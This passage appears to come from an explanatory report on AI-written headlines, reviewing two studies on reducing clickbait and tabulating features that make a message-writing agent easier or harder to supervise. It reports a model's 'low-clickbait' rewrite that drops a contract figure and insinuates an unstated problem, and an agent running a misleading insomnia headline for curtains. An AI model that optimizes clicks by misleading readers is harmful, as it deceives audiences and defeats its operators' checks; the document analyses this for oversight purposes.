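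In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) proposed giving a headline-writing model explanations as well as winning headlines. A language model looks at small batches of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won, for example because they focused on one person's story. The system tests whether each explanation improves the headlines a model writes across the whole training set, then searches for the best combination. The chosen explanations go into the model's input during training, so it learns to write headlines that fit them.

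Testing the explanations matters because a model can explain a result that was only luck. In Sudhir's own example, two Upworthy headlines got 19 and 26 clicks, each from about 3,000 impressions. The explanation given for the 38% difference in click-through rate is framing. If the headlines were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The research used 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary training 31.5% of the time, presumably with no preference in the remaining cases. The new headlines also had less clickbait and exaggeration and a wider vocabulary, although the training didn't target any of these directly. None of the alternatives, including penalising clickbait and using human experts' explanations, improved every measure.

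This is encouraging because it suggests that an operator can reduce clickbait without making headlines less appealing. But the evaluators' preferences aren't clicks from a live audience, and a headline can avoid exaggerated language and still be false. One explanation the method can use is the "curiosity gap", which the withholding headline relies on.

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, left the main model unchanged and steered it as it wrote. For each possible next word, their system computes

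score = log P(word) + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait

Two smaller models supply the engagement and clickbait scores, and the operator sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The clickbait model separated neutral headlines from clickbait almost perfectly, but a language model had written all the clickbait in its test, so real headlines would probably be harder to classify.

Aperstein and colleagues give example rewrites but no test on readers, and the examples are less reassuring than their conclusion. In one, the original reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty on, it became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The rewrite drops the figure and hints at a problem the original didn't mention. The penalty acts on style, so an operator would still need a separate check on facts.

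### Features that affect supervision

How well these checks work depends on the loop.

| Feature | Easier to supervise | Harder to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the messages | A person writes or approves all of them | The agent writes and publishes new ones |
| What the score rewards | Sales minus returns, with a cap on misled readers | Clicks alone |
| Factual claims | None, or only claims from an approved list | New claims, especially about health or money |
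| Who sees the messages | A broad audience that all sees the same ones | People an algorithm has picked out, such as bad sleepers |
| Undoing harm | The seller can contact and refund everyone affected | The harm is lasting, or the seller can't find the people affected |

These features interact. An agent that writes its own invitations to a free concert has few facts to get wrong, so a quick look at its messages may be enough. An agent that writes headlines for a sleep supplement could cause harm that a refund wouldn't undo.

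The curtain seller is somewhere in between. If the insomnia headline runs overnight, the owner can take it down in the morning, write to the buyers and offer them a refund. But the owner can't contact the people who believed the headline and didn't buy anything.
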